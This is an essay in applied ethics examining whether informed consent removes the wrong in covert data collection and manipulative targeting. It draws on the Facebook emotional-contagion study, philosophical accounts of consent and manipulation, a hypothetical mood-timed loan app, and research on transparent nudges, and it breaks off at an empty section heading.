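# Whether Informed Consent Removes the Ethical Problem of Covert Data Collection and Behavioural Influence

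## The argument that consent settles the matter

Covert data collection means gathering information about people who do not know this is happening, or who do not know what others can learn from the information. Covert influence is influence that a person is not aware of and could not easily notice. The two often go together, since a company that can tell when someone is anxious or short of money can more easily steer what that person buys. A common defence of these practices is that they stop being an ethical problem once people know about them and agree to them. This defence relies on informed consent, an idea familiar from medicine, where doctors explain a treatment and ask the patient's permission before carrying it out.

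### Collecting and steering

Data practices can be covert even when people know about the collection. A person may know that her phone records where she goes but not that anyone uses the record to infer things about her health that it does not state. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, called influence covert only if people could not easily detect it even if they tried to work out what was affecting their decision, so merely going unnoticed does not make an influence covert. They thought digital technology well suited to covert influence because companies hold detailed profiles of their users, apps and websites adjust to each user in real time, and people stop paying attention to devices they use every day.

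In 2017 an Australian newspaper reported on internal Facebook documents that described an ability to detect, from posts, pictures and other activity, when teenage users felt "stressed", "defeated" or "useless". Facebook said it had never used this information to target advertisements at teenagers but, as Susser and colleagues noted, it did not deny that it could. Uber's methods with its drivers were more visible. Drivers who tried to leave the app would see a reminder of their progress towards an earnings goal, which played on their wish to keep going until they reached it. Many drivers probably saw through the message. Susser and colleagues did not claim that every practice of this sort manipulates people.

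In *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*, Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014) described an experiment they had run on Facebook. For one week in January 2012, they altered the News Feed, the stream of friends' posts that Facebook shows each user, for 689,003 people. Some users saw fewer posts containing positive words, and others saw fewer containing negative words. Each of these posts had between a 10% and a 90% chance of being left out on a given viewing. Comparison groups lost a similar proportion of posts at random. Users who saw fewer positive posts wrote slightly fewer positive words, by about a tenth of a percentage point, and slightly more negative ones. Users who saw fewer negative posts did the reverse. These effects were tiny, at most 0.02 standard deviations.

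The reaction to the study was more about permission than the size of the effects. The researchers pointed to Facebook's Data Use Policy, which every user accepts before opening an account, as "constituting informed consent for this research". Cornell University's ethics board had decided that the project fell outside its remit because Facebook had run the experiment for internal purposes. In *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* (2014), the journal's editor-in-chief, Inder Verma, accepted that Facebook, as a private company, did not have to follow the federal rules on human-subjects research. But he was concerned that its practices might not have been fully consistent with the principles of obtaining informed consent and letting participants opt out.

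### Consent as permission

Consent here means permitting something that would otherwise wrong you, and so releasing another person from a duty. The philosopher and law professor Heidi Hurd (1996), in *The Moral Magic of Consent*, compared it to magic because a person who consents changes other people's rights and obligations simply by deciding to. Her agreement turns a trespass into a dinner party and a theft into a gift. The standard example is surgery, where cutting a patient open is treatment if she has agreed to it but may be assault if she hasn't. In law, a patient can use the lack of informed consent to establish battery, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*.

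Hurd thought consent could do this in two ways. It may transform the act so that it is no longer wrong, as with the dinner party. Or it may give what she called a "stained permission", where the act is still wrong in some sense but nobody, including the person who consented, has a right that the other person not do it.

Richard Healey (2018), in *Consent, Rights, and Reasons for Action*, objected to the idea that consent simply makes impermissible acts permissible. On his account, valid consent cancels a particular duty owed to the person who gives it. For example, Y ordinarily owes X a duty not to burn X's painting. Once X consents, Y no longer wrongs X by burning it. But if the painting is a masterpiece, Y may still have a general duty not to destroy great art, and if Y has promised Z to leave the painting alone, burning it wrongs Z.

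Even when someone has consented, the person they gave consent to can still wrong them. Healey imagined a patient who agrees to either of two operations, when the surgeon believes that one of them is much more likely to be better for her. Her consent cancels the surgeon's duty not to subject her to painful and invasive surgery but not the duty of care, so a surgeon who picks the worse operation still wrongs her. To know what consent has removed, one therefore has to know which duties existed before it was given. One also has to know what the person agreed to, since people consent to an act under some description of it. For example, a man who lets a doctor examine him for cancer has not agreed to the same touch for some other purpose.

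Not every "yes" has this power. Faden, Beauchamp and King (1986), in *The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence*, listed five elements that writers on medicine and law usually give for informed consent:

1. disclosure: the person receives the relevant information;
2. comprehension: she understands it;
3. voluntariness: she acts voluntarily in agreeing;
4. competence: she is capable of making the decision;
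5. consent: she actually agrees.

Philosophers often call consent valid when the person is competent, suitably informed and not wrongly pressured. They disagree about how much the person must understand. Hurd set a fairly low bar for validity in general, holding that apparent consent fails only under conditions that would also excuse a wrongdoer from blame, such as youth, insanity or duress.

Faden and colleagues rejected the five elements as a definition because a doctor about to have an operation may understand it very well without any disclosure. They argued that "informed consent" has two different meanings. It can mean autonomous authorisation, in which someone who has substantial understanding and is substantially free of others' control intentionally gives another person permission to proceed. It can also mean effective consent, which is whatever satisfies an institution's rules. A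 nineteen-year-old who gives her twin a kidney after careful thought has authorised the operation autonomously, but her consent is not effective in a state that sets the age for such decisions at twenty-one. Consent can also be effective without being an autonomous authorisation. When hospital staff talk of "consenting the patient", they mean getting a signature, and someone who signs may merely be going along with what an authority has proposed, much as a child submits to a punishment at school without giving permission.

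Privacy law establishes consent to the use of data in two main ways, which Solove (2024), in *Murky Consent*, called "notice and choice" and "express consent". Notice and choice predominates in the United States. A company posts a notice of its practices, and the law treats people as consenting if they keep using the service or fail to opt out, even if they never opened the notice. The approach began in the late 1990s as self-regulation by websites, and by 2023 about a dozen states had passed consumer privacy laws on the same model. Some federal laws, such as the one on children's data, require explicit consent instead. The European Union uses express consent. Under its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), consent must be "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous", and people give it by a statement or a clear affirmative act such as ticking a box. A pre-ticked box does not count,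 and people may withdraw their consent later. But consent is only one of six lawful grounds for processing personal data under the GDPR, and a company may instead rely on another, such as the performance of a contract or its "legitimate interests". Solove considers most consent under both approaches a fiction, and would give it much weaker legal force.

### The defence and its two routes

Set out in steps, the defence runs as follows:

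1. Covert data collection and influence wrong a person because she does not know about them and has not agreed to them.
2. If she gives informed consent, she does know about them and has agreed to them.
3. A practice that has lost the features that made it wrong is no longer wrong.
4. So if she gives informed consent, the practice no longer wrongs her.

This argument has considerable merit because it explains why recording someone's location can be stalking in one case and a welcome service in another. It also leaves the decision with the person whose data and choices are at stake. Solove points out that some people want to trade their data for discounts, and others gladly accept free services from companies that make money from their information. He thinks that respect for autonomy requires some freedom to make such choices, even when they are not in the person's best interest. Anyone who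 wants to overrule these people needs a reason beyond the fact that the practice would have been wrong without their agreement.

Anyone who rejects the conclusion must dispute a premise. For the argument to work, premise 1 must mean that the practice is wrong only because people do not know about it and have not agreed to it. If exploiting a person's low mood is also wrong, for example, it may remain wrong after she learns of the practice and agrees to it. Whether premise 2 is true depends on what "informed consent" means. If it means an autonomous authorisation, the premise is close to true by definition. If it means effective consent, the premise is a factual claim about what users know, and it may be false for many of them. A company that has only a record of clicks, but treats each click as an autonomous authorisation, changes the meaning of "informed consent" partway through the argument.

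Premise 1 also combines two complaints, "I did not know" and "I did not agree". Each has its own reply, and the defence is easier to assess if the replies are considered separately.

The awareness route responds to the complaint "I did not know." On this route, telling people about an influence changes the act itself, because the influence is no longer covert and so no longer manipulative. Susser and colleagues define manipulation as hidden influence, and they argue that once someone learns that another person is trying to influence her, she regularly takes this into account when deciding and can allow for it. Her agreement isn't needed. A shopkeeper who puts up a sign saying that he bakes bread near the door to make customers hungry is not manipulating them, on this view, even though he hasn't asked their permission. However, the route works only if manipulation has to be hidden, and philosophers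 disagree about that. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018) observes that guilt trips and nagging are hard to miss, yet people commonly call them manipulative. Susser and colleagues also don't think that a bare notice is enough. They argue that to neutralise an attempt at manipulation, the target would have to understand who is behind it, what strategies they are using and why.

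The permission route removes the person's complaint that she did not agree to the influence, though the influence itself may stay exactly as it was. In Healey's terms, she has cancelled a duty that the other party owed her, so the other party does not wrong her by going ahead. This requires an actual, valid agreement. A sign on a wall can inform everyone who reads it, but each person must give permission separately. The awareness route also requires the person to know about the influence while it is working on her, whereas the permission route requires her to know what she is agreeing to when she agrees. For example, a patient's permission for an operation, given the day before, still holds while she is unconscious.

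Consent might remove the ethical problem by bringing the influence into the open or by permitting it, and either can happen without the other. A user might discover that an app times its offers to her moods, and object, only for the offers to continue. If manipulation must be hidden, the app is no longer manipulating her, but she still hasn't permitted the influence. A man who is giving up smoking might ask his wife to steer him away from cigarettes in ways he won't notice. If his consent is valid, he has no complaint when she does so, even though her influence is still hidden.

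The awareness route would also establish more than the permission route. If it works, the practice is not manipulation, and nobody can object to it on that ground. If only the permission route works, the user has given up her own claim against the practice, but it may still be manipulative, and an outsider may still think worse of the company for engaging in it.

### A budgeting app in four versions

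Suppose a company offers a free budgeting app. The app has access to a user's bank transactions, which it needs to sort her spending into categories, and it also records how she uses her phone. From a run of small late-night purchases and hours of scrolling when she would normally be asleep, the company infers that she is feeling low. It then sends her a loan offer, because it has found that people accept more loans at such moments, and it earns a fee on each one. Suppose also that the offer is truthful, that its terms are the same at any hour, and that she is free to ignore it. The company influences her only by choosing when to send it. This is a form of targeting, which means fitting the content or timing of a message to what the sender knows or infers about the recipient.

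The app is invented, but it resembles cases that Susser and colleagues discuss. They imagined banks aiming advertisements for high-interest loans at people in desperate need of money. They also imagined a psychiatrist who advertises to people he suspects are depressed, and only at the times of day when he thinks they feel worst. They wrote that their account would give grounds for condemning the psychiatrist's tactics as manipulative.

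In the concealed version of the app, the company tells users that it reads their transactions to help them budget, but does not mention moods or the timing of offers. Users do not know about or agree to what is concealed, so the company cannot justify the practice by appealing to their knowledge or consent.

The policy version differs only in that the company states, in one sentence of a very long privacy policy, that it may infer users' emotional states from their spending and phone use and may time its offers accordingly. The user ticks a box at sign-up without opening the policy. Under notice and choice, the company could probably treat her as having consented. Under the GDPR, she has at least performed an affirmative act, though a regulator might well doubt that her agreement was specific or informed. It is also unclear whether the influence is still covert. She is unaware of it but could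 have found the sentence by looking, and people will disagree about whether that means she could easily become aware of it.

In the on-screen version, every loan offer comes with a line explaining that the app is showing it now because her recent spending and phone use suggest that she feels low. She can close the message. The explanation reaches her while the influence is happening, as the awareness route requires. But nobody has asked whether she minds, so the company can claim her permission only if continuing to use the app counts as giving it.

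In the requested version, the user has noticed that she spends money when she is low and regrets it afterwards, so she asks the app to watch for those moments and suggest that she move money into savings. The app collects the same data, draws the same inference and picks the same moments as before. Both routes seem open here, but the purpose has changed as well as her consent, because the prompts serve an aim of her own, whereas the loan offers earned the company a fee. Finding this version acceptable therefore does not yet show that her consent makes it so. It would help to compare it with a case where an app sends the same savings prompts without asking anyone, and one where a user knowingly asks for loan offers when she feels worst.

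## Manipulation and whether it must be hidden

The awareness route works only if manipulation has to be hidden. Several definitions of manipulation do not require this, and they lead to different conclusions about the budgeting app.

### The case for hiddenness

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Online Manipulation*, defended an influential version of the view that manipulation is hidden influence. They contrasted it with persuasion and coercion. Persuasion, in their sense, is an open appeal to someone's judgement, through argument or an incentive she can refuse. Coercion leaves her only one acceptable option. They imagined the manager of a car dealership who wants her sales team to work late. She persuades them if she points out that customers shop later on long summer days or offers overtime pay, and she coerces them if she threatens their jobs. Either way, the team know why they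 are staying late and could explain it afterwards. Victims of manipulation cannot explain their decisions in this way, because they did not know what was influencing them at the time.

Susser and colleagues hold that a manipulator must intend the influence to be hidden. The other person may not notice it at all, or it may be hard to notice because it undermines assumptions that people can usually rely on. Manipulators typically exploit weaknesses in the way people decide, such as a preoccupation with reaching goals, and they do better when they know a particular person's weaknesses. Susser and colleagues treat exploiting and targeting weaknesses only as means of imposing a hidden influence, and consider only the intention and the hiddenness strictly necessary.

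They supported this with two cases. You love martinis but ought not to drink. One group of friends, who don't want to feel like drunks themselves, openly tempt you with the finest martinis. Another group secretly agree to keep you sober, and post articles about the calories in alcohol where they know you will see them. According to Susser and colleagues, only the second group manipulate you, even though you would agree that they steer you towards the better decision. You knew what the first group were doing, so you could weigh it and then resist or give in, which you couldn't do with the second group's plan because you didn't know about it.

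The legal scholar Cass Sunstein doubted that anyone could say how much a person must know about an influence before it stops being hidden. Governments put graphic health warnings on cigarette packets without explaining the psychology that makes them effective, and it would be odd to call the warnings manipulative for that reason. Susser and colleagues answered that people need only a roughly correct idea of who is influencing them, how and why, not the psychology behind the influence. The average smoker can guess that health officials want to discourage smoking and are using fear and disgust to do it. The warnings would be manipulative, however, if the real reason for them were that the alcohol lobby had paid officials to turn smokers into drinkers.

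By this standard, Facebook would have manipulated teenagers "beyond any doubt" if it had aimed advertisements at them when they felt insecure, since few of them would have known why they were seeing those advertisements at that moment. Susser and colleagues called Uber's maps of busy areas clearly manipulative because the maps misled drivers by mixing current demand with predicted demand. They did not think it obviously manipulative to line up a driver's next ride before the last one had ended, since drivers might feel pressured by this but probably understood it. They viewed reminders about earnings goals the same way, but would worry if Uber secretly timed the reminders to the days when a driver's bills fell due.

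That last example is very close to the concealed version of the budgeting app, which is wrong on this account. The policy version probably is too. A user could find the relevant sentence if she looked, but when a loan offer arrives late at night she will still assume it came for some ordinary reason. Susser and colleagues expect little from standard privacy notices, because a notice short enough to read leaves out what people need to know and a complete one overwhelms them. They are equally doubtful about leaving people to manage their own data, since nobody can guard against an influence she doesn't know about. They would start by holding the companies to account.

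The on-screen version is a harder case. The user learns that the offer came because she seems low, but not that people in low moods accept more loans or that the company earns a fee on each one. She may well mistake the offer for an attempt to help. If the message also stated those facts, and she read and understood it, then on this account the company would no longer be manipulating her, whatever it hoped to gain. Susser and colleagues note that the political theorist Alan Ware made a similar argument about people's opportunity to consent, whereas theirs concerns awareness.

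### Manipulation in the open

Guilt trips and nagging are the obvious counterexamples to the claim that manipulation must be hidden. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on manipulation describes others, in which Irving wants Tonya to change her plans. He might warn her that her friends will scorn her, which is peer pressure, or make it clear that he will sulk and withdraw his friendship unless she does as he wants, which is emotional blackmail. She could hardly fail to notice either tactic, and emotional blackmail works only if she does notice.

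*(Online) manipulation* (Klenk, 2021) collects more detailed cases. In one, from the philosopher Anne Barnhill, a father thinks New York is too dangerous for his daughter to visit. He keeps telling her that he and her mother will be sick with fear, and she cancels the trip out of guilt. In another, from Moti Gorin, an employee is competing with a recovering alcoholic for a promotion. Without hiding his aim, he drinks in front of her, offers her drinks and describes the pleasures of drunkenness until she relapses and loses the promotion.

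Klenk added a digital case. Zaire, an expert in targeted advertising, has no plans to have children. As her thirtieth birthday approaches, she sees more and more advertisements for baby products. She knows how the targeting works and what the advertisers want, and she does her best to ignore them, yet she begins to doubt her decision. Someone who thinks manipulation must be hidden might reply that she is unaware of how the advertisements affect her feelings from one moment to the next. But that standard requires much more awareness than smokers have of the warnings on cigarette packets. If a rough understanding is enough for those warnings to count as open, then Zaire's advertisements are not hidden either.

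Susser and colleagues have a general reply to such cases. Either the person cannot resist the influence, in which case it is coercion, or she can resist and doesn't, in which case she has simply acted for bad reasons. This preserves their definition but fits the father's case poorly. Coercion, as they define it, leaves a person with only one acceptable option. His daughter may find the guilt unbearable, but she could still go to New York. If she could have resisted the guilt, then by this reply his guilt trip is no more manipulative than a frank conversation about crime rates. Most people would see an important difference between the two and would call the guilt trip manipulative.

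In their shorter paper, Susser and colleagues also suggest that people who seem to manipulate openly have usually tried to hide their strategy and failed. That may be true of a clumsy seducer, but Gorin's employee never tried to hide anything.

Klenk also objects that if manipulation must be hidden, an attempt stops being manipulation when the target notices it. On that view, a car salesman who plays on a buyer's pride has not manipulated him if the buyer sees what he is doing. Klenk thinks that whether someone manipulates should depend on what he does, not on how alert his target is. He also worries that the view could shift blame onto victims who might have noticed, and could encourage governments to educate the public instead of restraining the manipulators.

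This objection seems weaker than the counterexamples. Deception works the same way, since a lie that nobody believes deceives nobody, but the liar is just as much at fault. Susser and colleagues draw this comparison themselves, which is why they mostly assess "manipulative practices", meaning strategies that a reasonable person should expect to result in manipulation. The salesman's practice is manipulative even when it fails. If a user of the concealed app works out what the company is doing, she may escape its influence, but the practice is as bad as it was, and only openness from the company itself could change that.

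### Hiding only the intention

Perhaps the influence can be open as long as the manipulator hides his real aim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes two philosophers with similar views. Radim Belohrad claims that manipulators always project intentions that differ from their real ones. In Shakespeare's *Othello*, for example, Othello knows that Iago is trying to influence him but believes that Iago is acting as a friend. Gregory Whitfield makes the weaker claim that manipulators use methods that obscure their intentions and make those intentions deniable.

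This handles some open cases well. If the father is not really afraid and wants his daughter at home for his own convenience, his guilt trip does hide something. But a teenager who nags his parents for a new phone doesn't hide what he wants, and neither do adolescents who press a friend to smoke. Whitfield's condition doesn't seem to help, because the nagging would work just as well, and be just as manipulative, if the teenager could not deny what he wanted.

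Even so, on Belohrad's view, a company could explain its methods in detail and still manipulate a user by misrepresenting its purpose. If the on-screen message presented the loan as a bit of support in a hard week, the company would be projecting an intention it didn't have. To stop manipulating her, it would have to admit that it was trying to sell her a loan while she was likely to accept one.

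### Definitions without hiddenness

In *Manipulative Actions*, Noggle (1996) treated manipulation as an attempt to lead someone astray, which others now call the trickery account. He thought that we should meet certain ideals for belief, desire and emotion by believing what is true and attending to what is relevant, wanting most what we think we have most reason to do, and feeling emotions that suit the situation. To manipulate someone is to try to make her fall short of these ideals. One can do this by lying, or by raising someone's fear of losing her job during an argument about whose family to visit for the holidays.

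Noggle denied that the victim of manipulation must be unaware of it. He wrote that a person may be fully aware that someone is tempting her or playing on her emotions, and the attempt may still be manipulative and successful. In one of his cases, Satan tempts Christ, who is fasting, by reminding him that he could turn the stones into bread.

The ideals that count are the ones the manipulator himself accepts. Noggle modelled this on lying, which depends on whether the speaker believes what he says. A sincere influencer therefore doesn't manipulate, even if he is badly mistaken, though he may be doing something else wrong. Barnhill's version adds that the person influenced must fall short of the ideals in ways that are typically not in her self-interest.

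If the budgeting company times its loan offers to users' low moments because it expects them to want the money more than they think they should, it is tempting them, which Noggle counts as manipulation. Disclosure removes one fault, since leaving out relevant information in order to mislead is also manipulative, but it doesn't remove the temptation. The managers would not be manipulating anyone by Noggle's definition if they sincerely believed that a loan was just what a person in a low mood needed. Barnhill's definition also depends on whether such loans typically leave users worse off.

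The trickery account has trouble explaining nagging and emotional blackmail, which often involve no faulty belief or inappropriate feeling. Another account treats manipulation as pressure that falls short of coercion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an example from Faden, Beauchamp and King, in which a physician makes it clear that he will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient isn't convinced that he needs it, but he takes it because he is intimidated and wants to stay on good terms with the physician. He could have refused, though it would have been awkward. Most philosophers who write about pressure regard it as one of several forms of manipulation.

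The loan offers don't pressure the user, since she can ignore them without penalty, though they might if they reappeared every time she closed them. But the physician example shows why disclosure is the wrong remedy for this kind of manipulation. His displeasure influences the patient only because the patient knows about it, and warning the patient of it in advance would, if anything, add to the pressure.

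Several philosophers have said that manipulation is either trickery or pressure. This definition doesn't explain why we use a single word for both. Two recent accounts are attempts to identify what trickery and pressure have in common.

Klenk proposes that manipulation is careless influence. The manipulator chooses a way to get someone to do, think or feel something, without regard to whether it will reveal to that person any reasons they have for doing so. He applied this to notifications from the meditation app Headspace. The designers are not manipulating anyone if they chose the notifications because they show people reasons to meditate, but they are if they would have sent them anyway to keep people using the app. Klenk's *Interpersonal Manipulation* describes the same idea as negligence, and it covers emotional blackmail and peer pressure because people who use these tactics choose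 whatever works.

On this account, the company manipulates its users in all three versions with loan offers, because it chose its timing for the effect on sales. Even a full and honest on-screen message would not change that. The requested version can also be manipulative. If the app reminds the user why she wanted to save, it reveals her reasons to her, but if the company tests a hundred messages and keeps whichever one moves the most money, without caring why it works, it manipulates her even while doing what she asked.

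Klenk accepts that a great many commercial dealings, and much of what parents do with small children, will count as manipulation, because he thinks calling something manipulation is not in itself a criticism. This makes the verdict on the company less damaging than it sounds. A critic would still have to explain why the loan offers were wrong when most other advertising is not.

In 2025 Noggle offered a successor to his trickery account. According to his entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he now holds that manipulation works by inducing a mistake, either a faulty mental state or a weak-willed choice, meaning a choice against one's own better judgement. Pressure is manipulative when it gets people to choose in this way. The entry leaves open whether this account will convince people, and there is reason to doubt it. A parent who buys a phone under pressure from her teenager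 may have sensibly decided that peace in the house is worth the price, yet it still seems that the teenager manipulated her.

The mistake account fits the budgeting app better than it fits nagging. Weakness of will doesn't depend on ignorance. A user can read that the app is showing her a loan because she feels low, believe it, think she ought to refuse, and borrow anyway. Disclosure prevents manipulation here only if it prevents the mistake, and whether it does depends on how people respond to warnings.

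Shlomo Cohen, also in 2025, argued that no list of necessary and sufficient conditions will work. In his view manipulation is a cluster concept, and we apply it to influences that sufficiently resemble the clearest examples. The idea that unites them is a metaphor, that of operating a person like a mechanism. The metaphor fits better the more of certain features an influence has:

- the influencer intends to operate the person in this way;
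- he gets into her head;
- he exploits her psychological vulnerabilities;
- the influence is not transparent;
- it has effects she does not want;
- it departs from what people would expect in the situation.

Many of these features come in degrees, so there is no sharp line between manipulation and other influence. The concealed app has nearly all of these features. An on-screen explanation makes the influence more transparent and perhaps less unexpected, but the company still exploits a vulnerability, and many users will still regret the loans. Disclosure therefore makes the app less manipulative, but not necessarily acceptable. Susser and colleagues similarly suggest that manipulation may be a matter of degree, with an influence becoming less manipulative as its target comes to understand it.

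### What disclosure changes

The table applies the six accounts to the app. It assumes that in the first three versions the company chose its timing because people who feel low accept more loans, and that the on-screen message also mentions this reason and the fee.

| Account | Concealed | Policy | On-screen | Requested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covert influence | Manipulative | Probably manipulative | Not manipulative if the user takes the message in | Not manipulative |
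| Trickery | Manipulative if the company means her mood to outrun her judgement | The same | The same, though the company withholds less | Not manipulative |
| Pressure | No pressure | No pressure | No pressure unless the offers keep returning | No pressure unless the prompts become nagging |
| Carelessness | Manipulative | Manipulative | Manipulative | Depends on why the company chose the prompts |
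| Mistake | Manipulative if it works by inducing a mistake | The same | The same, but the message may prevent the mistake | Not manipulative if the prompts help her avoid mistakes |
| Cluster | Strongly manipulative | Strongly manipulative | Less manipulative | Slightly manipulative, if at all |

Disclosure alone can end manipulation only on the covert-influence account and its variants about hidden intentions, and even then the user has to understand the company's purpose as well as its method. On the cluster account, disclosure reduces manipulation. It may prevent the relevant mistakes on the mistake account, and it addresses part of what is wrong on the trickery account. It makes no difference to carelessness or pressure.

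All the accounts except Klenk's tend to imply that the requested version isn't manipulation, but for different reasons, as two further cases show. Suppose first that the app sends the same savings prompts without asking users or telling them how it picks its moments. On the covert-influence account this is manipulation, just as it was when your friends secretly posted articles about calories. On Noggle's 1996 account it isn't, provided that the company sincerely thinks saving is what the user has most reason to do. He compared this sort of influence to therapy. Now suppose that a user who understands everything asks for loan offers when she feels worst. This isn't manipulation on the covert-influence account, but on Noggle's account the company is still tempting her if it hopes that her mood will override her judgement.

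The counterexamples give good reason to think that manipulation need not be hidden. But reserving the word for hidden influence does not do much to defend the company. Susser and colleagues, who use the word that way, say there may be other reasons to question Uber's automatic queuing. In a later work quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Barnhill argues that for many practical purposes, agreeing on a definition matters less than identifying the feature that prompted the complaint and asking whether it is a problem. In the on-screen version, that feature is the company's decision to offer people loans when they are least able to judge them well. The company can keep acting on that decision even if users know all about it.

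## Awareness and whether it weakens an influence

Susser and colleagues think openness ends manipulation because people who learn that someone is trying to influence them can take this into account when they decide. This is partly a psychological claim that experiments can test. If people respond the same way whether or not they know what a company is doing, knowing may have done little for them. Much of the research concerns nudges, such as default options, which steer people through the way someone has arranged a choice, without forbidding anything.

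### What there is to know

De Marco and Douglas (2023) began *Nudge Transparency Is Not Required for Nudge Resistibility* with two ordinary nudges. A cafeteria puts healthy food at eye level so that more diners will choose it, and a driving-licence form registers applicants as organ donors unless they tick a box. A person might know three kinds of facts about either nudge. Environmental facts describe the setting, such as where the food is. Effect facts describe how the setting influences people, such as by making diners more likely to take the food in front of them. Nudger facts concern the person behind the nudge, such as the fact that someone who knew this effect put the food there to change what diners eat.

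Someone can know one of these without the others. Every diner can see where the salad is, but fewer have thought about how its position affects them, and those who have may still not know whether the staff put it there on purpose. A user of the budgeting app can see that a loan offer has arrived at midnight, but she may not know that people in low moods accept more loans, or that the company chose midnight for that reason.

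These facts can also be general or particular. The philosophers Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch wanted governments to inform people of "efforts to exploit their decision-making foibles", and a general announcement might be enough for that. The philosopher Luc Bovens asked for more. He thought a watchful person should be able to recognise "each token interference", meaning each occasion on which someone nudges her. The app's privacy policy would fail this test even if everyone read it. It says that the company may time its offers to users' moods, but a user who remembered this still couldn't tell whether tonight's offer was timed that way without the on-screen message.

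Writers on nudging also disagree about what it takes to be transparent about these facts. De Marco and Douglas distinguished four views:

- hypothetical disclosure: the nudger would be able and willing to defend the policy in public;
- actual disclosure: the nudger tells the public, or the people it nudges, about the nudge;
- hypothetical awareness: the person, or at least a watchful person, could easily become aware of the nudge;
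- actual awareness: the person is aware of it.

A government can meet the first standard without telling anyone anything. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularised nudging, drew on a principle of this kind from the political philosopher John Rawls, but Hausman and Welch rejected it as too weak. Actual disclosure doesn't guarantee awareness either, because people may not read or understand what they receive. People can also be aware of an influence without disclosure. Sunstein would recognise the cafeteria display as a nudge even if the staff hadn't put up a sign.

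People must actually be aware of an influence to allow for it; being able to find out about it is not enough. Most experiments only disclose the influence to participants, which does not ensure that they are aware of it.

### Resisting without knowing

Many writers on nudging think it should be transparent because people could not otherwise resist it. De Marco and Douglas set out the reasoning as an argument:

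1. A nudge is permissible only if it is easy to resist.
2. A nudge is easy to resist only if the person can easily become aware of it.
3. A person can easily become aware of a nudge only if it is transparent.
4. So a nudge is permissible only if it is transparent.

Most people who accept the first premise hold a weaker version of it, that there is a strong reason not to use a nudge that is hard to resist. The third premise is close to true by definition if "transparent" means hypothetical awareness. De Marco and Douglas argued against the second premise. Yashar Saghai gave the most developed defence of it. He held that people can easily resist an influence only if they have the capacity to notice the pressure and inhibit the urge it triggers, and nothing in their circumstances makes these capacities much harder to use.

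Their first counterexample involves Giovanni, a chief executive who wants his workers to buy the expensive, unhealthy snacks in the company cafeteria and secretly has the snacks placed at eye level. Jacob, who works there, has avoided unhealthy food for years because he wants an athletic body. He looks past the snacks and picks something healthier. Jacob has no idea that the position of food affects what people choose, or that Giovanni arranged it, and he couldn't easily have found out. According to De Marco and Douglas, he still resisted the nudge easily.

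De Marco and Douglas add the case of Liliana to answer the possible objection that Jacob didn't resist anything, because the display never tempted him. Liliana is on a diet, and the display tempts her a little. She reminds herself why she wanted to eat well and that one exception tends to lead to another, and she leaves the snacks alone. Someone might still object that she overcame the temptation but left the effect of the nudge in place. To answer this, De Marco and Douglas change the story so that she imagines the chocolate pudding as mud and stops wanting it. She still knows nothing about Giovanni's plan.

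De Marco and Douglas accept that one way to resist a nudge is to intend to defy it, which requires knowing about it. A critic could still insist that this is the only way, but then it would be hard to see why resistibility mattered so much. A diner who wants cake might see it on the lower shelf of a cafeteria that promotes salad, and take it without difficulty. On the critic's definition, the cafeteria would be doing something seriously questionable to her merely because she didn't know about the nudge.

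These cases show that people can resist an influence without being aware of it, but Jacob and Liliana already know what they want. Many nudges work on decisions that people have hardly thought about. A user of the budgeting app who has a rule against borrowing late at night can ignore the concealed offers as easily as Jacob ignores the snacks. Another user may mistake a passing urge to borrow for a sensible decision, and so never begin to use the self-control that Liliana used. Learning that low moods make people borrow could matter a great deal to that user.

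De Marco and Douglas also say that there may be other reasons for openness, such as holding nudgers to account. A concealed influence can be objectionable even if it is easy to resist.

They doubted even the weaker claim that transparency tends to make nudges easier to resist. Suppose an employer enrols its staff in a pension scheme by default and tells them it does so because defaults increase saving. Some employees may think harder about the decision and conclude that the scheme suits them. Others may take the default as advice from someone who knows more about pensions than they do. In both cases, the explanation makes them less likely to opt out.

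### Defaults that come with an explanation

Bovens suspected that nudges "work best in the dark". To test this, researchers usually give one group a nudge and another group the same nudge with a message explaining it. Bruns, Fillon and colleagues (2025) combined 117 such results from 23 publications, with 15,855 participants, in *Comparing transparent and covert nudges*.

The explained nudges changed behaviour slightly more than the unexplained ones, by 0.12 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.23). Explaining the nudges had no clear effect on perceptions, reactions or intentions. The difference was 0.04 standard deviations for outcomes a policymaker would welcome, such as trust in the source of the nudge, and 0.05 for unwelcome ones, such as a sense of restricted freedom, with both confidence intervals including zero.

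We can't safely conclude that explaining a nudge makes it stronger. Smaller studies tended to report larger effects, which can happen when researchers don't publish disappointing results. Two statistical corrections for this gave effects on behaviour of −0.09 and −0.04, neither distinguishable from zero, but a third gave 0.40. When Bruns and colleagues separately analysed studies that included a group with no nudge, they found no difference between explained and unexplained nudges.

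The results count against Bovens's suspicion, but mainly for defaults, since 88% of them were about defaults. Only two results came from field experiments, both about food, and these averaged 0.02.

Michaelsen (2024), in *Transparency and nudging*, reviewed much of the same research and agreed that disclosure almost never made nudges less effective, but explained why this might be weak evidence about awareness. Several studies tested participants' understanding of the disclosure with simple multiple-choice questions, and often only about half or fewer answered correctly. In one pair of experiments, about a third of participants noticed a preselected option without any help, and almost 60% noticed it when a message pointed it out. In another experiment, 71% of students noticed a default that nobody had mentioned. If many people miss the disclosure and many others don't need it, people who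 receive it may know little more than people who don't.

The participants also had reasons to cooperate. In the most common task, the default committed them to answering extra survey questions without pay, which helped the researchers who approved their work and sometimes their payment. Some messages told participants that accepting the default would help the researchers achieve their aims, which is closer to a request than a warning. In one study, the message alone had a larger effect than the default it was supposed to explain.

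The stakes were usually low as well. In one exception, the default would have given away €8 of a €10 fee, and disclosure made no significant difference there either. Michaelsen mentions a few studies suggesting that people who did understand a nudge behaved much like everyone else. He thinks that if disclosure made people strongly object to nudges, the experiments would have shown some sign of it by now. That seems fair for small favours and charitable gifts, but the evidence is less reassuring about higher-stakes decisions such as taking out a loan.

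### Warnings about targeted advertising

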